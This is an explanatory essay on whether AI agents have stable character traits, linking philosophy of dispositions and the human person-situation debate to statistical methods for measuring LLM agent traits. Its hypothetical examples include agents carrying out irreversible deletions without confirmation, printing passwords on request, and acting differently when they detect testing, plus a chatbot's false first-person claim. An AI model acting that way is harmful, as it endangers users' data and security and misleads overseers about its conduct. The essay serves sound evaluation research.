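# Whether AI agents have stable character traits, and what those traits predict about groups of agents

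## What is a character trait, and when is it stable?

A character trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that recurs across situations and distinguishes one individual from another. Psychologists have tried to measure traits such as honesty and conscientiousness in people for about a century. Users now also describe AI agents, which are programs built on language models that write software, search the web or deal with customers, as cautious or stubborn. Accurate descriptions could help a developer choose an agent for a job, and perhaps predict how several agents will behave when they work together. Judging whether a description is accurate first requires knowing what the trait word means.

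*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had the same job and the same supporting software but ran on different models. The agents had to build the database program SQLite with a tool that records which lines of code a test has run. At one point the build failed because the machine had no compiler. The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 planned once at the start and then issued long batches of commands. The agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrated its checks as it worked, with phrases like "let me check".

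An observer might well call the second agent cautious. That is a prediction about runs that nobody has recorded, because the log already contains every command and sentence from this one. It implies, for example, that the agent would also check before deleting a customer's files, and would do so more often than the other agent. A single log gives very little support for that prediction. Talking about checking may not even be correlated with being careful, and Zhao and colleagues labelled this way of writing "energetic", a word for a style of language.

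### Models, agents and dispositions

A language model is a program that takes a text and produces a probability distribution over possible continuations. Software builds a reply piece by piece by drawing a continuation from this distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again. The context is all the text the model receives before it responds, including instructions and the conversation so far. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's numerical parameters, whereas a new system prompt does not.

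A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent is a language model that runs in a harness and works on a task over many steps. Both agents in the SQLite case had the same harness, so the difference between them most likely came from the model. It could also have come from chance, because each continuation is a random draw and the same agent may act differently on two attempts at the same task. One pair of runs cannot show which explanation is right.

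A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions now hold. A trait is a disposition that recurs across situations and distinguishes one agent from another, and an agent's character is the set of its traits. These definitions don't refer to feelings or an inner life. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a method for giving agents a summary of how their partners behave. The paper treats repeated failures and drift away from the goal as traits, without assuming that language models have intrinsic human-like traits.

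Traits are propensities (what a system tends to do) rather than capabilities (what it can do). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives vengefulness and attachment to a particular concept of fairness as examples of propensities. It notes that some propensities, such as a readiness to punish, can help cooperation in one context and provoke conflict in another. Capabilities and propensities require different evidence. One success proves that an agent can find a security flaw, but to learn whether it tends to report the flaws it finds, an evaluator has to count how often it does so across many occasions.

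### Conditional claims and their exceptions

To call a glass fragile is to describe how it would respond if struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis rejected the obvious analysis of such dispositions, crediting the refutation to C. B. Martin. On that analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus exactly when it would give that response if the stimulus occurred. Lewis applied it to people as well as to glass, since an irascible man is one who would become angry if provoked.

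The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) describes cases in which an object's response to a test doesn't match its disposition. Packing around a fragile glass can stop it from breaking when struck, although most people would say the glass is as fragile as ever. Philosophers call the packing a mask because it blocks the response but leaves the disposition in place. A fink is a device that creates or removes a disposition at the moment of testing. In Martin's example, a device attached to a dead electrical wire senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time, so the wire would carry current if a conductor touched it, even though it is dead now. A mimic produces the response without the disposition. Lewis's example is a styrofoam dish that would break if struck, but only because a man within earshot hates the sound of styrofoam and would tear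 the dish apart.

Each of these has a counterpart in software. If an agent tends to ask for confirmation before it deletes files, a system prompt that forbids questions masks that tendency. A harness that halts every deletion until a person approves it makes a reckless agent look careful in the log, which is mimicry. A harness that passes the task to a more careful model as soon as a risky command appears is a fink, because the test for recklessness takes the model being tested off the task.

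Philosophers disagree about how to handle these cases. Lewis proposed that the object must have an intrinsic property that, if the object kept it, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. This works for the wire, but not obviously for the packed glass, whose molecular structure stays in place throughout a blow that fails to break it. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defended the simple conditional instead. In their view, the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck but keeps the disposition to break when struck without packing. The two sides agree about what the glass would do in each case but disagree about which of these facts the word "fragile" should describe.

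On either view, a claim that an agent has a trait is incomplete without the conditions under which the agent shows it. The encyclopedia distinguishes conventional dispositions, such as fragility, whose names leave out the stimulus and the response, from canonical ones, such as the disposition to break in response to a blow. "Cautious" is a conventional description, and a nearly canonical version of it is "asks for confirmation before deleting files, where no instruction forbids questions." Two people can check the second description and get the same answer.

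David Manley and Ryan Wasserman pointed out a further difficulty, which is that one thing can be more disposed to break than another, while a simple conditional is either true or false. They proposed measuring a disposition by the proportion of relevant cases in which the object would give the response. This suits agents because a language model yields probabilities, and an experimenter can estimate the proportion by running the agent many times. Deciding which cases are relevant is harder, and psychologists studying human traits had faced the same problem decades earlier.

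### The dispute over human traits

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published tests that gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classwork, games and other settings where they had reason to think nobody would find out. Cheating in class was only weakly linked to cheating at games, though the link should have been strong if honesty were a single broad trait. Walter Mischel, the psychologist who later made such results famous, described the assumption behind this research as stable rank order, meaning that a child who is more conscientious than a classmate in one situation should also be more conscientious in the next.

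Psychologists measure rank order with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1, where 0 means two measures have no linear relation and +1 means they have a perfect increasing one. The cross-situational consistency coefficient is the correlation, over a group of individuals, between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Mischel reviewed decades of these coefficients. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, he also reviewed studies that compared test scores with conduct, for instance by checking whether people who score high on introversion spend more time alone. Zhao and colleagues credit him with finding that correlations of both kinds rarely exceed 0.30.

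A correlation of 0.3 means that one measure accounts for 9% (0.3 squared) of the variance in the other. If Ann behaved more honestly than Ben in one situation, the chance that she will do so again in another is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin flip, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* treats prediction as the definitive test of whether a trait is useful, and the traits studied up to 1968 did badly on that test.

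Experiments in social psychology supported the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Psychology* reports the figures philosophers cite most. In one study, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a public telephone's coin return helped a woman who had dropped some papers, compared with 4% of those who had found nothing. In another, 63% of unhurried passers-by helped a person in apparent distress, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

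Many psychologists had left this "situationist" movement by the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*. The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman then took it up, Doris from *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) onwards and Harman in papers from 1999. They used it to criticise virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of moral theory. A virtue in Aristotle's sense makes a person act well across the varied circumstances of life. Doris and Harman argued that if finding a dime determines whether someone helps, few people can have such a virtue, and observers who explain conduct by character are mistaken about its cause. Harman even suggested that there may be "no such thing as character", in a passage quoted in *A Response to Harman*.

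The experiments are weaker evidence here than they seem, because they compared groups of people in different circumstances. The percentages show how much a circumstance can change a whole group's behavior, but not whether the same individuals would be the more helpful ones in both conditions. Similarly, a harder exam can lower every pupil's score without changing their ranking. The experiments still pose some difficulty for virtue ethics, which needs people who help reliably, not just people who help more than others do. Reliability also matters to a database owner choosing an agent. If an agent deletes data every week without asking, it matters little that its rivals do so more often.

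Neither philosopher denied that individuals differ. Doris rejected robust traits, which hold across widely different situations, but accepted local ones. For example, a man may be reliably honest at work but not at home. A review of Doris's 2002 book *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the worry that he doesn't say how narrowly a trait should be defined. The man's trait could be narrowed to "honest about financial disclosure" or "honest where his ambition is at stake". Each narrowing makes the claim more likely to be true but less useful, until the trait is little more than a list of things the man has already done.

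Harman later took a milder position. In *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), he wrote that social psychology does not show that traits don't exist, though it should undermine anyone's confidence that they obviously do. He distinguished traits as regularities in what people have actually done from traits as dispositions that cover what they would do elsewhere, and thought it more reasonable to believe in the regularities. Such regularities may be enough for judging past conduct, but they are hardly enough for someone about to deploy an agent, who needs to know what it will do in a new setting. Unlike someone studying human character, though, an experimenter can start the same model from the same context a hundred times, change one sentence of the system prompt, and start it a hundred times more.

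### Averages, profiles and distributions

Seymour Epstein published the most influential statistical reply in 1979. He argued that the critics had relied too heavily on single acts. One act is a poor measure of honesty or sociability, just as one exam question is a poor measure of a pupil's knowledge, because luck and the peculiarities of the question can affect the result more than what the pupil knows. Epstein found low correlations when he compared people's behaviour and feelings on single days, but the correlations rose steeply when he compared averages over many days.

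The arithmetic is older than the dispute. Suppose that every individual has a personal average and that each act departs from it at random. Averaging over k acts leaves the differences between individuals untouched and divides the variance of the random part by k. If single acts correlate at r, two averages of k acts each correlate at

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.2 and 25 occasions, it gives 5 / 5.8, or 0.86. So differences in averages can be very stable even when the correlation between single acts looks negligible. For Ann and Ben, the chance that their order repeats is about 56% from one act to another and about 83% from one 25-act average to another.

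The improvement does not carry over to predicting the next single act. Under the same assumptions, an average over 25 occasions correlates at only about 0.42 with one further act, and no number of earlier occasions can raise this above 0.45, the square root of 0.2. Epstein's title, which promised to predict "most of the people much of the time", was accurate. Knowing a person's trait helps considerably in predicting their behavior over a month, as Epstein argued, even though the critics were right that it helps little in predicting what the person will do at a particular moment.

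The formula also assumes that the k occasions are a random sample of the situations the trait is supposed to cover, and this assumption is easy to break. Twenty-five mornings in the same classroom give an excellent estimate of how a child behaves in that classroom, but they don't show how the child behaves in the playground. In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that averaging behaviour over many occasions of one kind made it steadier over time, while consistency from one kind of situation to another stayed low. Evaluators of agents can easily make the same mistake, since running one prompt 25 times is much less work than writing 25 different situations.

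Mischel's own answer, developed with Yuichi Shoda, was to describe a person by a profile of if-then statements instead of treating variation between situations as noise. For example, one boy might lash out if other children tease him and comply if an adult warns him, while a second boy does the reverse. Averaged over both situations, the two would look equally aggressive, and the average would not show a teacher when each is likely to lash out. In observations of children at a summer camp, many such profiles recurred over the weeks. *From Personality and Assessment (1968) to Personality Science, 2009* (Mischel, 2009) presents this work as a new way to think about the structure of personality. It makes clear that Mischel had objected to one conception of traits and had never denied that individuals differ.

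Some defenders of virtue ethics give a related answer, that people can have good reasons to act differently in different situations. A wise person sometimes fights and sometimes flees, and the hurried passers-by in the helping study had agreed to give a talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this answer as plausible for some cases but weak for the dime study, since no one would offer a missing coin as a reason for refusing help. Joel Kupperman's *Indispensability of Character* criticizes the idea that traits are uniform across all contexts as naive and an easy target. An agent that asks before deleting files but not before reading them varies as a careful person would, so scoring it as half cautious would be a measurement error.

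William Fleeson had people report several times a day how they were behaving at that moment. He found that a typical person passes through most of the range of behavior, and may be outgoing at lunch and withdrawn by three o'clock, but that the average and shape of each person's distribution are stable. His work became Whole Trait Theory, which defines a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) applies the theory to language models. In its summary of the theory, the average supplies the stability, while goals, beliefs and emotions account for the variation around it. Two extraverts with the same average may therefore differ in spread, and for some purposes the spread matters more. For example, an agent that takes moderate risks every day poses a different danger from one that is timid for weeks and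 then wipes a disk, even if their average risk-taking is the same.

These replies are compatible, and the dispute is now much less heated. The mainstream parties treat behaviour as the joint product of person and situation. It is still an open question whether to describe the person's share as one number, a profile over situations, or a distribution. The more detailed descriptions are more accurate but need far more observations. A profile with a separate entry for every situation also can't be used to predict behaviour in a new one, which is the statistical version of the objection to Doris's local traits.

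### Three tests of stability

"Stable" has at least three meanings in this literature, and much of the disagreement came from people who tested one and drew conclusions about another. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these meanings in a study that starts from 318 measurable features of how agents act and write.

Repeatability is agreement between occasions of the same kind. To measure it, Zhao and colleagues randomly split each model's runs on each type of task into two halves and average the feature in each half. They then calculate the correlation, r, between the two sets of averages across all combinations of model and task. Because each half contains only half the runs, they correct r with the Spearman-Brown formula for k = 2, which is 2r / (1 + r). They require a corrected value of at least 0.7, since the average of a feature that falls below this depends on a few unusual runs.

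Consistency is agreement across different kinds of situations, which Hartshorne and May studied in children. An agent that always checked its work scrupulously in programming jobs but never in customer service would have a repeatable habit, but not a general trait of carefulness. For each pair of task types, Zhao and colleagues correlate the models' averages on one with their averages on the other, then take the mean over all pairs. They set the threshold at 0.3, the same figure that cast doubt on human personality research in 1968. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the human figure comes largely from single measurements while the model figure comes from averages over many runs, and averaging alone raises a correlation.

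Difference between individuals is the requirement that people forget most easily. If every agent on the market apologised at the same rate in every setting, apologising would be steady and predictable, and it would distinguish no agent from any other. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between individuals:

ICC = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals).

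This measure is 0 when all individuals have the same average, and 1 when each individual always does the same thing but some individuals differ from others. The threshold is 0.10, and 79 of the 318 features passed all three tests.

A threshold of 0.10 is less lax than it sounds. In the simple model behind the Spearman-Brown formula, the intraclass correlation equals r, the expected correlation between two single acts of the same individual. If r is 0.10, averages over 30 runs drawn at random from the same range of tasks have a reliability of 0.77.

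A large difference in behaviour can produce a small intraclass correlation. Suppose half of a population of agents ask for confirmation at 70% of risky steps and the other half at 30%. Each half is 0.2 from the overall mean of 0.5, so the variance between agents is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no act that happens half the time is 0.25. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.04 divided by 0.25, or 0.16, even though the first half ask more than twice as often as the second.

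When one agent of each kind faces a single risky step, the more cautious one asks and the other does not in only 49% of cases. In 42% they do the same thing, and in 9% only the less cautious agent asks. Over 25 such steps, if the decisions are independent, the more cautious agent asks more often in over 99% of comparisons. A firm whose agents take thousands of risky steps a day can therefore plan around the difference, but if the cautious agent takes a single risky step on the firm's production database, there is still a 30% chance that it will not ask.

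## Can a language model have traits without being a person?

If traits are tendencies in behaviour, a language model can in principle have them. Many people would object that a trait like caution belongs to persons, who have fears and reasons for holding back. Philosophers have argued about a similar objection for decades, though usually about belief rather than character. They disagree about whether behaving as a believer would is enough to have a belief, or whether something more must be true of a thing's mind or machinery.

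Suppose an agent declines 95 of 100 risky requests, such as requests to delete a customer's records. If the trials are independent and drawn at random from one range of situations, its long-run rate of declining is probably between 89% and 98%. Philosophers of any school could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether the agent is cautious.

### Traits as clusters of dispositions

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that having a personality trait is nothing more than matching a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions people associate with the trait word. A hot-tempered person, for example, reacts angrily to minor provocations, shows frustration quickly and cools off slowly after a fight. Someone who matches only half of the cluster is an in-between case, and neither "yes" nor "no" quite answers whether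 they have the trait. Schwitzgebel argues that belief works the same way. Believing there is beer in the fridge amounts to being disposed to say so, to look there when one wants a beer, to feel surprised if there is none, and so on.

On this account, the 95 refusals are evidence about one disposition in the cluster for "cautious". A dispositionalist would also want to know about the others, such as whether the agent makes a backup before a large change and prefers reversible commands to irreversible ones. The five trials in which it went ahead matter too, because Schwitzgebel separates excused exceptions from real departures. A man who tells a thirsty guest that he has no beer, because he wants to keep it, still believes that he has some. His denial gives no reason to expect him to act as if the beer were gone after the guest leaves. Similarly, if the owner had confirmed in all five trials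 that a backup existed, the agent's compliance would not count against its caution. If nothing distinguishes the five trials from the other 95, they are lapses, and more are likely in other situations.

Schwitzgebel's clusters also include conscious experiences, such as the surprise at the empty fridge. An agent that feels nothing could therefore match only part of the cluster. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, which he was writing in 2025, he gets round this with a reduced notion, belief*, that leaves experience out. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets five conditions:

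- It consistently gives that answer when someone asks directly.
- It often produces the claim, or text consistent with it, when the claim bears on another answer.
- It rarely produces a denial or a claim of ignorance.
- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing.
- It keeps these dispositions unless new evidence appears.

Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 met these conditions for common knowledge like this but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, its reply began with iron and ended with cobalt. He applies the asterisk only to belief and related notions such as knowing and remembering. But he holds that beliefs have the same structure as personality traits, so it would be a small extension to call an agent cautious* if it has the behavioural part of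 the cluster.

### Traits as patterns that predict

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. In Dennett's view, a system really is a believer if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and its beliefs are those included in the most predictive interpretation. He applied the strategy to people, clams and chess computers. It rarely predicts a chess player's exact move, but it can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

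Dennett saw that this might count too many things as having beliefs. A lectern's behaviour fits the theory that it believes itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we could already predict that it would stay put without the theory. Similarly, if an agent declines 95% of all requests, including requests to open a harmless file, calling it "cautious" doesn't help us predict its behaviour any better than saying that it usually declines.

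In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett gives a more exact test. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. Listing the outcomes of 100 trials takes 100 bits, one for each trial. Describing them as "declines, with these exceptions" takes about 33 bits, 7 to give the number of exceptions and 26 to identify them, so the agent's record contains a real pattern.

An agent that consistently declines risky requests in a test may not be cautious. It may decline any request that contains the word "delete", and if every risky request in the test contained that word, both descriptions would fit equally well. An interpretivist would check which description better predicts the agent's responses to new requests, including dangerous ones in mild language and harmless ones that mention deletion.

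Sometimes neither of two competing descriptions predicts better overall. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman differently. Each predicts her well over the long run, but they disagree in some important cases, and each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about whose interpretation is correct. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, objects that there are infinitely many ways to divide data into pattern and noise, and that Dennett's criteria fail to show that only some of the patterns are real. This is a serious problem for a theory of what exists, but it matters less to someone deploying an agent, who can choose between descriptions by how well each predicts new cases.

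Researchers have begun to test how well this kind of interpretation works for language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) examines whether models' outputs are stable enough for the pursuit of goals to be the best explanation of them, and concludes that their behaviour in games suggests so but does not settle the question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and a decision for others, such as whether to order a test.

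Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief about each case. For a yes-or-no decision they assume

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and α and β are constants for each question. The simple formula matters because a sufficiently flexible one could encode any behaviour at all in a single number. Here a stronger belief can only push a given decision in one direction. The researchers estimated z from a model's answers to one kind of question and used it to predict its answers to the other kind.

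For highly capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. They also ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. A belief about one patient's kidneys isn't a trait, but an evaluator could use the same design to study caution, by estimating it from an agent's responses to some kinds of risk and using that estimate to predict its responses to others.

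### The demand for a single cause

Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were formulae in a language of the brain, and he required more than successful prediction to count them as real. As Dennett reports his view, the pattern people see in behaviour is real only if a hidden process contains a purer form of the same pattern, which noise then obscures in the behaviour. Applied to character, this would mean that the 95 refusals reveal a trait only if one state of the system produces them.

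The demand matters in practice. An agent may decline to delete files, send payments or reveal passwords because a single internal estimate of danger rises in all three cases, or because it learned three unrelated habits from three sets of training examples. The results of the 100 trials could be identical either way, but an agent with the single estimate is more likely to decline a kind of risky action that its training did not include.

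Dennett answers Fodor with pictures of black bars made of dots. He made one set by printing sharp bars and adding stray dots, and another by repeatedly sharpening the contrast of a blurred pattern. Only the first set started as sharp bars, but "black bars" describes both well. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the more realistic example of an animal looking for food, which it does in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. One chemical mechanism is unlikely to underlie all of those actions and no others. The phrase "looking for food" is worth keeping because it groups actions that no description of the chemistry would group together.

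Schwitzgebel adds that requiring a particular architecture would confine a theory of belief to humans or some other biological group. He imagines two friends with the same opinions, feelings and habits but different internal machinery. If philosophers reserved "belief" for one friend, people would soon need a new word for what the two share, and would use it more often than "belief".

These replies count against the claim that a trait word means a single internal cause. People called one another cautious long before they knew anything about neurons. Evidence about internal causes could still help predict behaviour outside the test. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that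 large models' internal states track truth well and that altering those states reliably changes behaviour, but that coherence is only moderate.

A researcher looking for a single cause of the 95 refusals would need similar evidence about risk. She would look for a state that, for both payments and deletions, rises with danger and leads to fewer refusals when she suppresses it.

### The demand for reasons

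Aristotle sets a different requirement in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a firm and lasting character. A cashier who gives the right change only because a camera is recording her isn't honest by this standard, because she doesn't choose the act for its own sake. The 95 refusals likewise show at most a habit, because counting them doesn't reveal why the agent refused.

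*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes why it is hard to test a language model for moral competence, the capacity to identify and weigh morally relevant considerations. The review draws on a roadmap for such testing by Haas and colleagues. One obstacle is the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Another is that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint.

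An evaluator can test part of this requirement through behaviour. She can repeat the requests after changing a relevant fact, such as whether a verified backup exists, and then after changing an irrelevant one, such as the file's name. If refusals fall only after the first change, the agent is responding to what makes deletion risky. Using situations unlike any in the training data would make it less likely that the agent is merely reproducing that data. Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Dennett quotes, valued Aristotle's account of practical reasoning for the order it describes in intentional action, though she thought it would be absurd as a description of actual mental processes. Tests of this kind can look for that order.

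Motive is harder to establish. Switching off the camera reveals the cashier's motive, and an evaluator can try something similar by removing signs that the agent is being tested. But an agent could respond correctly to risk in every situation without caring whether the customer loses anything. A follower of Aristotle can reasonably deny that such an agent has good character, which matters for praise, blame and responsibility. It matters much less to an operator who wants to know whether the agent will decline the next request, since the operator can also predict that from a habit.

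### Two ways to misuse a trait word

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to things that aren't human. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that language models provoke it so strongly because, for most of history, open-ended and meaningful language came almost entirely from people, which made fluent language a good sign of a mind. Freire and colleagues call the resulting illusion "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and warn that it may persist even when people know they are talking to a program.

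One mistake is to infer feeling from a description of behaviour. Freire and colleagues distinguish attributions of agency, such as planning and self-control, from attributions of experience, such as pain and pleasure. "Cautious" describes what an agent does, but cautious people are often afraid, so it is easy to imagine that the agent is afraid too. The best-known dispute about feelings in a language model began in 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations with a model called LaMDA. In *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) quote his explanation that his opinions about its sentience came from his religious beliefs. They use one theory of consciousness to argue that such a model can't be conscious, so their conclusion depends on that theory. Their simpler point, that a thermometer receives information about temperature without feeling warm, is harder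 to dispute.

It may also be wrong to assume that traits that usually occur together in people occur together in a language model. A clerk who won't delete records without permission is probably careful with passwords too, so her employer might trust her with both. But an agent could decline every risky deletion and still print a password on request, if its training covered only deletions. Only testing can show whether traits group in models as they do in people. The 95 refusals are a poor reason to trust the agent with passwords until someone tests how it handles them.

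A model's descriptions of itself can also mislead. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analyses 395 exchanges from 50 sources and identifies 19 types of wording that can make a program seem human, including expressions of vulnerability, which suggest that someone could hurt the system's feelings. The paper deliberately selects exchanges that someone had described as humanlike or harmful, so it can't show how common such wording is. In one exchange, Meta's chatbot mentioned an almost-new portable air conditioner "that I never ended up using". A chatbot has no air conditioner, so even this one case shows that a model's first-person statement need not describe the model. An agent's statement that it is cautious is useful evidence only if such statements have matched its refusals in the past.

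The opposite error is to reject a trait word that predicts correctly. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They can predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when he dials to order 500 shares. But if they don't see that many other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way, they have missed something real. An engineer who refuses on principle to call any program cautious or reckless has a similar problem. She can list 100 actions from the log, but she can't predict from the list alone how the program will handle a request that isn't on it. If the log shows frequent risky deletions and she insists that the agent merely predicts text, she ignores a useful warning about what it may do next.

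*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the intentional stance, which treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, is a harmless shortcut for thermostats but causes real confusion with language models, because their sophisticated outputs lead people to keep attributing mental states to them long after this is just a convenience. That is a good reason to leave feelings out of the description, but a weaker reason to stop using the stance to predict behaviour. DeVrio and colleagues cite a study of news websites by Ryazanov and colleagues that distinguishes "anthropomorphism of convenience", which describes a system's behaviour in non-technical terms, from genuine projection of thought and feeling onto the technology.

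### Consciousness and moral status

Correctly ascribing a trait to an agent doesn't establish whether the agent is conscious. Freire and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey, about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Much of the disagreement is about whether the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness or something biological is also needed, and counting how often an agent refuses requests can't settle that question.

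Whether an agent has stable traits is also separate from whether it has moral status, meaning that others can wrong or harm it. If moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, an erratic animal could have it even if a perfectly consistent agent does not. Responsibility for an action is another separate question, because it may require acting for reasons in Aristotle's strong sense.

### A rule for cautious ascription

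Anyone who says an agent has a trait should state the behaviour, the conditions, the comparison group and the expected rate. For the agent in the example, the statement might read: "When a user asks for an irreversible deletion with no backup and the system prompt doesn't mention confirmation, this agent declines about 95% of the time, compared with an average of 70% for ten other agents in the same harness." "Cautious" can then be shorthand for that sentence.

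Comparing an agent with others can change which trait word fits it. If it declines 95% of requests for risky deletions and the other ten agents decline 99%, it carries out such requests at five times their rate, and "reckless" would be the better word. Even if it compares favourably with the others, it will still carry out about 50 risky deletions a day if it receives 1,000 requests.

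## How can a trait be defined from behaviour alone?

The sentence "this agent declines about 95% of risky deletions" describes only the agent's behaviour, not what happens inside it. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, give claims of this kind a mathematical form and apply it to more than twenty language models. They call their view behaviourist because it defines traits by a model's inputs and outputs.

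### From responses to scores

The definition starts with a distribution of contexts, d(c), which gives the probability that the model receives context c. In practice, the experimenter usually picks questions at random from a data set. Given a context, the model produces response r with probability p(r | c). The probability of seeing context c together with response r is therefore d(c) × p(r | c).

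A trait measure is a function that takes a list of these context-response pairs and returns a score. For truthfulness, the score might be the share of questions the model answers truthfully. A trait is a particular score on one such measure, such as a truthfulness of 0.9.

Both the questions and the answers vary by chance, so an experimenter who repeats the test gets a distribution of scores. A model has a trait consistently to the extent that its scores stay close to the trait's value. Ward and colleagues measure closeness by the mean squared deviation,

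MSD(ŝ) = (1/n) × [(s₁ − ŝ)² + … + (sₙ − ŝ)²],

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores from n batches of questions and ŝ is the trait's value. They include this condition so that a model producing random answers doesn't count as having a trait that it showed by luck in one batch.

Suppose model A gets truthfulness scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 on four batches, and model B gets 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. Both average 0.9, but B's scores vary more. A's squared deviations from 0.9 are 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.005. B's are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.03. The averages alone don't show that 40% of B's answers in one batch were untrue. Questionnaires for people have the same weakness. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* points out that two people whose behaviour varies by different amounts can choose the same answer.

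The result also depends on the value assigned to the trait. A's mean squared deviation rises to 0.015 when measured from 1.0 instead of 0.9, so its record fits "truthful about 90% of the time" better than "always truthful".

How much deviation luck can explain also depends on batch size. If every answer independently had a 90% chance of being true, the expected squared deviation for batches of 10 questions would be 0.9 × 0.1 / 10, or 0.009. Luck could then easily explain A's 0.005, while B's 0.03 might mean that something about the bad batch, such as its topic, affected the answers. For batches of 100 questions, the expected squared deviation is only 0.0009, so both models would be more erratic than luck can explain.

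This causes a problem for the paper's own measurements of consistency. Most of the experiments draw every batch at random from one set of questions and mark each result as a yes or a no, so the spread of scores depends almost entirely on the average and the batch size. With batches of 100, a model that averages 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.03 for a model that averages 0.9, even if both models always give the same answer to a repeated question. Ward and colleagues note that middling scores have wider distributions. To learn more than the average, an evaluator would have to group the questions by topic or setting and compare the groups.

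A character is a list of traits, represented mathematically as a vector of scores. A model acts as a consistent character on a given distribution of contexts if it consistently shows every trait on the list. To demonstrate this for one trait, the researchers asked models 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to LGBTQ people and repeated the sampling 100 times. GPT-4 expressed the least hostility and had the narrowest distribution of scores, though scores near zero tend to have a narrow distribution anyway.

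### Intention as a change of response

An evaluator can judge truthfulness one answer at a time, but judging intention requires comparing what an agent does with what it would do in other circumstances. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason to act were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed regardless, he would still have a reason to start it, so the damage to the car was a side effect.

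A language model intends an outcome with its response if it gives a response with a different meaning when the context guarantees that the outcome will happen anyway. In one exchange, a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 intended its first response to get the user to seek medical help.

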